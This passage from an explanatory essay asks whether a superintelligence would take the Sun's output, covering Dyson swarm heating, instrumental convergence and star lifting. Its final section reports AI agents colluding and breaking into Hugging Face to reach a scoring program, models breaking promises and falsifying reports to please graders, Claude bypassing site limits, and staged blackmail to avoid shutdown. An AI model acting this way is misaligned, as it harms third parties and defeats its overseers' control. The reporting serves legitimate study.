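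Timing the collectors' orbits works better. If each collector has a period of exactly a quarter of a year, it orbits at 0.40 times Earth's distance from the Sun and repeats the same pattern relative to Earth every year. The builders can then choose its starting position so that it never crosses the plane of Earth's orbit when Earth is lined up behind it. Alternatively, each collector could turn edge-on whenever it enters the column. On a random orbit, it would spend an average of seven minutes a year in the column, in practice one passage of about four hours roughly every thirty years. Turning edge-on would lose the same fraction of output, 1.4 × 10⁻⁵.

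Either scheme needs working guidance, and so does the swarm itself. Lacki calculates that in a full swarm at Earth's distance, with unguided collectors on random orbits, each collector would typically be in a collision within about two months. The fragments could then multiply fast enough to grind the swarm down in a few days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that a full, unguided swarm on randomized orbits would destroy itself immediately. Careful builders would start with orbits that do not cross, but Lacki finds that the planets' gravity can make them cross within millions of years.

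An AI running a Dyson swarm would already be steering every collector around the others, so sparing Earth's sunlight would require only one more traffic rule. But Earth would depend on that rule for as long as the swarm existed. Abandoning the swarm would not promptly restore the sunlight, because collisions would grind the collectors into dust, which blocks more light than the same mass of intact collectors until it clears.

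Builders could also close the swarm completely and light Earth artificially. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a forum discussion, raises the possibility that an AI kind enough to leave Earth alone could redirect sunlight to it using few resources. Flat mirrors would waste most of the light, because sunlight reflected from Mercury's distance would spread over a patch more than two million kilometers wide before it reached Earth, for the same reason that the hole has to be so large. Lamps near Earth, running on power beamed from the swarm, would waste much less. If a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable power and half of that becomes light, replacing all of Earth's sunlight takes 10¹⁸ watts, or 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. That is about a five-thousandth of the sunlight that the plain hole would let through, although the lamps would need to be built and maintained.

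### Too much heat

A gap or a set of lamps could also leave Earth far too hot, because the planet would receive its normal sunlight (g = 1) as well as the swarm's infrared. With F = 340, the balance gives 337 K (64 °C), a warming of 49 K. Balbi and Lingam put the start of a "moist greenhouse", in which a planet can lose much of its liquid water, at about 330 K. If Anyone Builds It also says, without a calculation, that the infrared would cook Earth unless the builders aimed it carefully.

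The builders could direct the waste heat away from Earth. A flat radiator sends almost nothing out along its own plane, so turning the radiators edge-on to Earth would spare it most of the heat. The builders could also release the heat somewhere else. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes collectors very close to a star that send power, perhaps by laser, to factories elsewhere. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a sphere at Earth's distance that radiated the Sun's whole output would be at 394 K, not the 255 K given in the paper. Radiating that output at 255 K takes a sphere 2.4 times as wide. Factories that used the Sun's whole output and released their heat at 255 K would therefore need radiators with a larger total area than a sphere at Earth's distance, and if those radiators surrounded the Sun, Earth would be inside.

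*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) works through such a case for solar cells. Cells lose efficiency as they warm up, and pv magazine reports that at Earth's distance from the Sun, those in Peters's design would be at around 400 K, with an efficiency limit of 25 percent. Smaller spheres would be even hotter or would take too much of Earth's sunlight. Peters concluded that only a sphere larger than Earth's orbit could both keep the cells cool enough and let life on Earth continue.

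A complete sphere outside Earth's orbit would still be fatal. Sunlight would reach Earth freely, but the inside of the sphere would warm the planet from every direction, by 140 K according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A larger sphere would warm Earth less. For a simple black shell, the energy balance gives a warming of about 130 K if the shell is just outside Earth's orbit and 44 K if it is at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun.

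As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial sphere at that second distance, covering 22 percent of the sky. It would generate 15.6 × 10²⁴ watts, which is 4 percent of the Sun's output and about 800 billion times humanity's energy supply. It would warm Earth by less than 3 K and require 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, or 40 percent of Mercury's mass.

The amount of silicon the partial sphere needs and how much it warms Earth both depend on the panels' design. Spread over the area covered, the silicon would form a layer 0.2 mm thick, similar to an ordinary solar cell, and thinner cells would need far less. Panels that gave off heat equally from both faces would warm Earth by five or six kelvins, according to a simple energy balance. Peters gives the cells a black outer layer to cool them, which sends more of the heat outward and probably explains the lower figure of three kelvins. That is still about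 as much warming as the world is currently on course for, and Peters says people would need some way to control the planet's temperature before trying to build the sphere.

### The heat limit on Earth

Industry on the ground could overheat Earth long before anyone finished a swarm. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam put this heat at only about 0.04 watts per square meter of Earth's surface today, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. But it grows in step with energy use, and cutting carbon emissions would not remove it.

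For heat released at the surface, Balbi and Lingam's balance gives a warming of

ΔT = T₀ [(1 + 4Q / (1 − A)S)^(1/4) − 1],

where T₀ is 288 K, Q is the waste heat per square meter, A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects (0.3), and S is the sunlight at Earth's distance (1,361 watts per square meter). They use two danger marks. A rapid warming of 6 K might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, according to ecological models they cite, and a warming of 42 K brings on the moist greenhouse.

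A warming of 6 K requires Q to be 20 watts per square meter. Over the whole planet that is 10¹⁶ watts, about 550 times humanity's present energy supply, or nine doublings. A warming of 42 K requires about 4,600 times the present supply, or twelve doublings.

| Growth of energy use | Time to 6 K | Time to 42 K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 percent a year | 630 years | 850 years |
| 2 percent a year, roughly the average since 1800 | 320 years | 430 years |
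| 15 percent a year | 45 years | 60 years |
| Doubling every two years | 18 years | 24 years |
| Doubling every year | 9 years | 12 years |

The thresholds are uncertain, but an error of a factor of two in the tolerable heat moves each date by only one doubling time. The growth rate matters far more. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) uses the boiling point of water as its limit and still finds only 67 years at 15 percent growth, against 1,000 years at 1 percent. It applies the 15 percent, which is the recent growth rate of AI's electricity demand, to all human energy use from the start. AI now accounts for only about 0.3 percent of that energy, so if AI alone grew at this rate, the limit would come about 40 years later. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company with an interest in moving industry off the planet, but this does not change the physics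 of the heat balance.

The last two rows are closer to what an AI in charge of automated industry might do. Binder's doubling time rises from about a year to closer to two if the automated economy avoids fossil fuels. Growth would also start more slowly, with electricity taking about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Nine doublings would then take roughly 13 to 20 years from the arrival of AI that can do all human work. At these growth rates, the oceans would delay the warming by a few doublings at most, because at the power that eventually brings 42 K of warming, waste heat could warm the top 100 meters of the sea by about 18 K a year.

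Solar power on the ground heats the Earth less, because it mostly uses energy that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam count as extra heat only the light that dark panels absorb and the ground would have reflected. For ideal panels, that is 0.3 watts of extra heat for each watt of power. But the amount of land limits how much power the panels can supply. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4* estimates that panels on all of Earth's land would supply about 6 × 10¹⁵ watts, only 300 times the present supply, and they would leave no room for crops or forests. Fusion and fission avoid that limit, but all the heat they release adds to what the Earth already receives from the Sun.

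Machines can tolerate more heat than people can. More than four further doublings separate a warming of 6 K from a surface at the boiling point of water, so an AI that did not care about life on Earth could keep expanding there well after conditions had become deadly. If Anyone Builds It suggests that such an AI might even boil off the oceans as coolant. That would cool the machines for a while, but the steam would stay in the atmosphere, and the planet would still have to radiate the heat away.

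The same limit gives any fast-growing industry a reason to move into space. The power that would warm Earth by 6 K is less than one part in 30 billion of the Sun's output, and in space, builders can keep adding radiators. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) describes off-world computing as a "thermal quarantine zone". It warns that a vacuum insulates rather than cools, and that each data center must run long enough to keep as much heat off Earth as its launch released. If a launch releases 500 megajoules per kilogram and the hardware uses 50 watts per kilogram, that takes about four months. Moving into space early could therefore protect Earth from industrial heat, provided the industry did not go on to surround the Sun.

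## Arguments about motive: whether a superintelligence would want the Sun's whole output

The usual reason for expecting a superintelligence to want the Sun's whole output is that energy and matter help with almost any aim, so an AI would want them whatever its final goal, much as people with very different plans all want money.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), using the example of a chess-playing robot that would want more computing power. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Self-Aware Systems, adds that the robot would also want money for chess books and tutors. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the 2008 paper, Omohundro generalized the argument to space, time, free energy and matter, and warned that an AI would not automatically care whom it hurt in getting them. By "drives" he meant tendencies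 that will be present unless designers deliberately counteract them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the case into two claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might care about nothing except calculating digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things, including resources, would help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom used both claims in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

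Applied to the Sun, the argument needs five premises, and each could fail:

1. The AI has goals about the world and picks the actions that it expects to serve them best. This fails if it has no goals of its own, or cares only about its internal state. If Omohundro's robot wanted only to increase the number in its memory that counts its wins, it could change the number and never play.
2. More energy and matter would help with those goals. This fails if the goal is small or soon finished.
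3. The help is worth the cost of getting them. This fails if the effort, delay or risk is too great.
4. The gain continues all the way up to the Sun's whole output. This fails if additional energy stops being worth its cost somewhere below that.
5. Nothing else stops the AI. This fails if it also cares about people, or if rivals can block it.

The first three premises show only that the AI would want more energy than it has. The conclusion that it would take everything also depends on the last two, which have been defended much less.

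Omohundro supported the first premise with an argument about wasted effort. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and never end up better off. He expected that an AI able to rewrite itself would remove such inconsistencies and consistently maximize some goal. Bostrom was more cautious, noting that an agent has little to gain from removing all its inconsistencies if it seldom meets anyone able to exploit them.

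### Goals with limits

The most direct way to resist the argument is to imagine an AI with a modest goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes one that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this AI because it would delay the milk.

Bostrom thought that limiting an AI's goal to a certain quantity or place would work less well. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then, as long as it had nothing better to do, keep using more resources to check that there were 32. One that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the universe to build defenses around that planet and computers to plan how to use it.

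Both examples depend on the AI having almost no reason to avoid using more resources. Suppose the paperclip AI starts with a one-in-a-million chance of having miscounted, and each new check cuts that chance tenfold. If it dislikes using the resources for a check even a billionth as much as it values the finished paperclips, it stops after three checks. A very slight dislike of using resources would therefore keep this AI from expanding, provided its designers can instill one that lasts.

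Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the chance of success counts, however small, then the paperclip AI's thousandth check promotes its goal, but few people would infer much about its behavior from that.

In his 2024 essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky first compares the AI to a billionaire who will not give a stranger $77. He then defends the fourth premise with three reasons to expect at least one superintelligence to want all the sunlight.

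The first argument is commercial. If a company built an AI that escaped to the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and left everyone alone, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Companies want AI that can cure cancer, and Yudkowsky thinks that training a system on ever harder problems also trains it to be tenacious. He compares such a system to the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but does not give up a pawn without a reason.

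This is a good argument that companies will build persistent AI, but an AI can be persistent at a task without wanting more resources. The chess engine Stockfish plays to win every game but never tries to obtain a faster computer. The commercial pressure also lasts only while developers can replace their systems. A contented superintelligence could end that pressure by preventing anyone from building a successor, although doing so would itself be ambitious.

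Yudkowsky's second reason concerns a satisficer, an AI that looks for a good enough result instead of the best one. Building a second AI that maximizes the same goal would be a good enough way to achieve it, and might even take the satisficer the least effort. The simplest kind of limit, which covers only the AI's own effort, would therefore not rule out this plan. It does not follow that a satisficer would choose to build a maximizer, since many other plans would also be good enough. A limit on everything the AI causes, including the actions of its successors, would rule the plan out, but nobody knows how to specify one.

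The third reason is that training might give an AI many goals, and a single open-ended one is enough to make more energy always worth having. If each of a hundred goals independently had a 1 percent chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, it would be about 10 percent. Yudkowsky expects open-ended goals to be common because training has no particular reason to add a limit on space, time or effort. Nobody knows the right percentage, and goals that come from the same training might well share the same limits, in which case their chances would not be independent.

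Most people seem to be counterexamples to the claim that intelligent agents want all the resources they can get, since they show no sign of wanting the universe. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has ever offered it to them. His objection to this evidence is fair, and it also means that we could learn little about a strong AI from the modest behavior of a weak one.

Even if he is right about open-ended goals, this third argument shows only that an AI would want more energy. The AI would have to weigh the open-ended goal against its other ninety-nine, and if one of those is the welfare of people on Earth, it might collect a great deal of energy and still leave them their sunlight.

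### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. To represent ignorance about an AI's goals, they usually draw the goals at random from all possible ones, then ask which choices the AI would probably make.

Gallow finds much less convergence than Bostrom expected. He proves that in any single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. He also distinguishes what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to earn it because he values the time more. Some people answer that acquiring resources would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that this assumes something about its desires, since a drawback is just something the agent does not want.

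The result for single choices does not settle much about energy, because an AI would collect energy for what it makes possible later. For sequences of choices, Gallow does find a bias toward keeping options open. In one example, an AI is offered a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and the AI's desires for them are independent and follow the same distribution, the first prize has a 10% chance of being its favorite, so there is a 90% chance that the AI waits.

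Stored energy is similarly useful because it can go to many projects. But Gallow doubts that the bias amounts to a drive for survival or resources. If an AI with random desires could choose between a safe option that left it no further choices and a round of Russian roulette that led to more, it would often prefer the roulette.

The best-known theorems come from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 modeled an agent moving between states that carry different rewards. They considered every way of shuffling the rewards among the states and found that at least as many arrangements favored the move with more options as favored the move with fewer. An agent that has been shut down can't move to any other state, so most arrangements favor avoiding shutdown. They conjectured, but did not prove, that AI would also accumulate resources at others' expense.

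Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues against this method by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favor going there. Either designers could make AI safe by giving it a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an AI will do. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second conclusion, which would also undermine the prediction about shutdown. He adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, so the behavior of an agent with shuffled rewards is informative only if training could easily have produced that agent instead.

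In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends convergence. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers all the lotteries another offers and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. The agent is practically certain to choose that position if its set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. General-purpose resources such as energy come close to meeting this condition when the agent gives up nothing to get them.

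Real choices usually involve trade-offs, and then there may be no single ranking of options by power that fits every goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the AI can choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The boost raises any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An AI that likes three outcomes and hates one prefers the veto, which guarantees a good result. An AI that likes only one outcome prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Nobody can say which option an AI would choose without knowing more about its goals.

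Tarsney thinks convergence predicts an AI's behavior best when the AI has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Such power would tempt most agents that maximize a goal, unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to sacrifice a great deal in the attempt. He expects convergence to predict relatively little in a world of many comparable powers. An AI with sole control of self-replicating industry in space would be close to the first case. Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and he allows that some might be averse to seeking power.

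### More energy, or all of it

Thorstad mainly objects that the usual argument conflates three claims: that resources are useful for many goals, that many agents will pursue them, and that many agents will pursue them to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The theorems and most of the informal arguments support the first claim, and some support the second. The third requires further assumptions about what else the AI values. Thorstad, for example, hopes to be paid every month but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

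How much an AI should risk to get more energy also depends on how it values an amount of energy E. Suppose it already has a millionth of the Sun's output, which is 20 million times humanity's present energy supply, E₀. It can try for the rest, but if it fails, it will be left with only E₀.

| Value of energy E | Largest risk of failure worth taking |
| --- | --- |
| E/E₀ (in proportion to the amount) | 99.9999 percent |
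| log₂(E/E₀) (each doubling is worth the same) | 45 percent |
| E/(E + E₀) (the value levels off) | about 1 in 10 million |

All three AIs want more energy and would take the rest of the Sun's output if doing so took no resources and carried no risk. The AI in the first row would risk almost anything to get it, while the one in the last row would give up at the slightest danger. We can therefore infer very little about how hard an AI would push for the whole Sun from knowing that it wants more energy.

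Bostrom would reply that expansion becomes much easier as technology matures. A single self-replicating probe could in principle start the colonization of much of the universe, so even marginal gains might be worth having. This argument is reasonable for an AI with no rivals and reliable machinery, and Bostrom limits it to such cases. He notes that competitors may already hold the resources, and that an AI unsure whether other superintelligences exist would face strategic questions that nobody fully understands.

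### Taking the Sun apart

Builders might go beyond a Dyson swarm, which would collect the Sun's light but leave most of the solar system's matter in the Sun. They might also remove that matter, a process called star lifting. For example, they might heat the Sun's surface or use strong magnetic fields to drive gas off it, then collect the gas for fuel or construction.

Jessica Taylor's *On Eating the Sun* argues that an AI far more intelligent than people would do this, using at least half the Sun's mass-energy for computers, fuel and other machinery. She expects it within 10,000 years and calls that estimate conservative. Her reason is a physical limit that the physicist Seth Lloyd applied to an imaginary one-kilogram "ultimate laptop". A computer with energy E can perform at most

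2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Most of an object's energy is locked up in its mass, according to E = mc², so one kilogram allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, can in principle run on very little power. Taylor concludes that an advanced AI would need energy mainly as material for building computers. By that standard, a perfect Dyson swarm is a poor harvest. Over the five billion years or so that the Sun has left, it would collect about one part in 3,000 of the Sun's mass-energy.

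Taylor expects the same result however power is divided. If one coordinated power controls the solar system, it will want to develop technology quickly, and hard computations need a lot of hardware. It might hesitate to do anything irreversible, but she thinks it would go ahead because it could later convert the machines into other machines. If several powers compete, each gains an advantage from having more machines and better technology, so any that left the Sun alone would fall behind.

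The competitive half of the argument is stronger in one respect, because it does not require anyone to want the Sun for its own sake. But rivals can also deter one another, and Tarsney's analysis gives little reason to expect a general rush for power when seeking it is dangerous. The coordinated half depends on the goals of whoever is in charge. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* objects that if humans stayed in power, they probably would not dismantle the Sun, because most would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies. The commenter thinks humans would probably do so only for a very bad reason, such as a fanatical dictatorship.

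Removing half the Sun in 10,000 years also looks difficult. Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface and out of its gravity takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, so lifting half the Sun would take roughly 1.9 × 10⁴¹ joules, as much as the Sun emits in 16 million years. To meet the deadline, the builders would need about 1,600 times the Sun's present output. They could get the energy by fusing some of the hydrogen they removed, since each kilogram fused releases enough to lift more than 3,000 others. But if only 1 percent of the power turned into heat, the machines would give off 16 times as much heat as the Sun does now. Taylor's essay offers a motive for star lifting but no design that deals with this problem.

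### Turning inward, or waiting

A superintelligence that lost interest in the outside world, as some people expect advanced minds to do, could still want more energy. Bostrom calls it "entirely unwarranted" to assume that a superintelligence with no rivals would need only enough computers to run its mind and perhaps a virtual reality. Additional computers could run the mind faster and for longer, or fill the virtual world with more lives, and additional matter could provide backups and defenses. Turning inward would reduce an AI's demand for energy only if the AI were also content with a fixed amount of inner life. It might have that goal, which orthogonality allows as easily as any other, but a preference for virtual worlds does not imply it.

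Another possibility is that an AI would take resources and then wait. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed this "aestivation hypothesis" to explain why astronomers see no aliens. To aestivate is to sleep through a hot summer. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Reversible computers avoid most erasures, but they still have to correct errors. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 K, which sets the cost at 3 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will level off near 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and the same energy will pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures.

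That would be a strong reason to postpone computing, but not a reason to leave the Sun alone. Sandberg and colleagues assume that nearly all goals benefit from resources, and the civilizations they describe expand to secure raw materials before going dormant. A burning star wastes fuel that an AI could use later, so the hypothesis predicts that astronomers should find such waste strongly suppressed. An AI that followed this strategy might want to take the Sun apart to save its hydrogen.

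Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that waiting for the sky to cool is usually pointless. Erasing bits means moving disorder somewhere else, but it does not have to go into the background radiation. A civilization with a hot object and a cold one can run an engine on the heat flowing between them, and use the engine to push disorder from its computers into the cold object until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects start from equilibrium, and waiting does not increase that number.

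The universe is full of matter that is far from equilibrium. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting makes sense only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to equilibrium. Even then, it could enclose some of the background radiation in a large container, treat it as a new cold object and continue. The cooling of the universe thus gives the civilization another reason to seize matter, including matter that is otherwise useless. Bennett and colleagues admit that their model is crude and that a more realistic treatment of cosmic expansion might undermine both sides of the argument.

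Neither side gives a reason to stop at a small share of the Sun's output. Both assume a civilization that wants as much computation or useful work as possible, so their calculations cannot show that an AI would want this.

### The same swarm for good ends

An AI that served people well could also want the Sun's output, because that energy could support far more people than Earth can hold, or power their travel to other stars. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race to superintelligence, hope for something similar. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* quotes a footnote in their book in which they write that life from Earth, including superhuman minds, "should eventually go forth and fill the stars with fun and wonder." They object to attempting this soon, before anyone knows how to do it without killing everyone.

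A swarm around the Sun would therefore not show whose goals it served, just as the glow of a distant sphere would not. Continued daylight on Earth would be somewhat better evidence, since an AI that cared about people would leave them enough light and keep the swarm from overheating the planet. But an AI that served only a few people might do the same, and so might a misaligned one that had some other use for a living Earth.

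## Experiments and incidents: whether present AI systems take more than they need

Researchers can already test some predictions of the arguments about motive on a small scale, although no AI in 2026 could mine a planet. If training on hard problems makes a system tenacious, as Yudkowsky expects, models trained that way should sometimes exceed the limits people set for them in order to finish a task. They should also acquire computing power, access or money along the way if resources help with almost any aim.

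However, persisting at a task differs from accumulating resources. An AI that took the Sun's whole output would have to keep acquiring resources long after any ordinary task was done, and almost all the evidence from present systems is about how they behave during tasks.

### Training and the pursuit of reward

AI companies train their strongest models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking.

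As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically. Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If R is how often a copy writes code in a given style, then the difference

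R(grader prefers it, leadership opposes it) − R(leadership prefers it, grader opposes it)

is positive when the model sides with the grader. As a check, the researchers applied the method to three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or leadership. It mostly identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

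They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to favor the grader increased during training, while its choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

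In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

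Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early snapshot and about 68 in the late one. The late snapshot broke the promise about as often before this extra training as it did after being trained to believe that finishing was what counted, so it already acted as if it held that belief. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

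This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to exceed a limit to get a better score. The evidence comes from intermediate snapshots of o3, not the public version, and Højmark and colleagues restrict their main claims to the kinds of coding task they tested. The effect also varies in size between models. Training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in another, Kimi K2.5.

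*Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, plausibly because working out what the grader wants earns reward on every kind of task, while a specialized trick works on only one. In the model, reward-seeking wins out even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough, and the variety needed follows roughly a power law in that initial rarity. If real training works the same way, the varied training that makes an AI useful for science and engineering would also favor reward-seeking.

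An AI that seeks reward does not necessarily want more energy. Højmark and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI that cared only about its score might seize control of the grader. It could then give itself full marks, as Omohundro's chess robot does by changing its own count of wins. It would need more resources only if the score had no upper limit or if it wanted to defend the grader against everyone else. A model might also please its grader for the sake of some other goal, for example to avoid being modified. How much it wanted would then depend on that hidden goal, and the experiment cannot distinguish such a model from one that cares only about its score.

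### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted

In the largest incident so far, in July 2026, AI agents (AIs that work through many steps on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with the research group Redwood Research and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

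The investigators had other AI agents read the transcripts of 100 of the agents that joined in the busiest hour and label the motive or motives each one expressed.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
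| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In about 60 percent, the main motive was to get at the scoring program, and in about 30 percent it was to get solutions or records. METR did not have time to check the labels closely, so the exact counts could be wrong, but the overall picture of agents trying to pass a test fits the transcripts it quotes.

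The behavior in the third row is closest to the prediction that AI will collect resources useful for many purposes. The agents took over a cloud computing environment that an outside customer was renting, and later obtained administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's systems. METR does not know whether they used those credentials. Many agents had only a vague hope that the attack would turn up something useful, and some wrote that general capabilities would help the whole group.

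They also took far more than they needed. Within hours of first making contact, they had worked out answers that would have passed. They kept going for days because they believed the scoring program would check how they had found the answers, but OpenAI ran no such check. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip AI, which keeps checking because of a tiny remaining doubt, these agents thought their answers would probably be rejected.

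At least one agent stopped when the doubt was small. Near the end of its run, it considered another experiment on the scoring program but dropped the idea after estimating that the experiment would help in less than 5 percent of cases and might carry a risk above 20 percent to its own task. Another agent, which had organized much of the cheating, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after finding no connection between it and the test, although its transcript ends soon afterward. Agents that valued access for its own sake would have had less reason to stop. One or two cases cannot establish how the rest would have behaved, particularly since many runs ended abruptly on July 12 for unknown reasons.

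Some agents gave up their own chances to help others by volunteering for experiments likely to ruin their own task. Agents nearing the end of their runs also passed their notes to agents with time left. A project could therefore outlast any single agent, as an industrial project in space would have to, although the agents' goal was still to pass the test.

The incident is more worrying as evidence about restraint. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided against shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's machines. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

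The agents that communicated were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, and they were usually ones whose tasks happened to be impossible. But of 533 agents already in contact when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased system that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". In a summary of the same name, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5 percent of the activity to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The persistent model's larger share fits Yudkowsky's expectation about tenacity, but METR did not investigate how training had produced the behavior, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

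### Smaller oversteps on real websites

Most known cases are much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude models during tests and internal work. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted real forms when they should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access control, and got around a limit on one of their tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

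According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behavior as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not finish the task as given. Claude came closest to taking something of value when it took data behind a fee, which it did to answer a question someone had asked. Other cases look more like error than ambition. In one, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, apparently while making up example content for a form.

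A month earlier, Anthropic had reviewed a set of more serious cybersecurity incidents and named two recurring problems. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in narrow pursuit of a task. An AI that controlled heavy industry could do enormous damage through recklessness alone, without seeking to accumulate resources.

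The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI developers. These incidents show that overstepping is widespread, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many tasks ended without trouble.

### Training that carried over

Developers can also train models to behave better, and some of that training works well beyond the situations it covers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied three staged dilemmas in which an AI could pursue its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of trials on average.

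Researchers at Anthropic first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which reduced the rate only to 15 percent. Examples in which the AI also explained its values reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them to about 1 percent. Examples in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice worked equally well with one twenty-eighth as much text, although the model never practiced the situation in the test. When the researchers left out the step that rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, the rate rose to 19 percent.

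In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise reduced misbehavior substantially by training models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow. They also found that two models given identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. Developers therefore have some influence over what a model learns to value, but good examples alone do not determine which values it learns.

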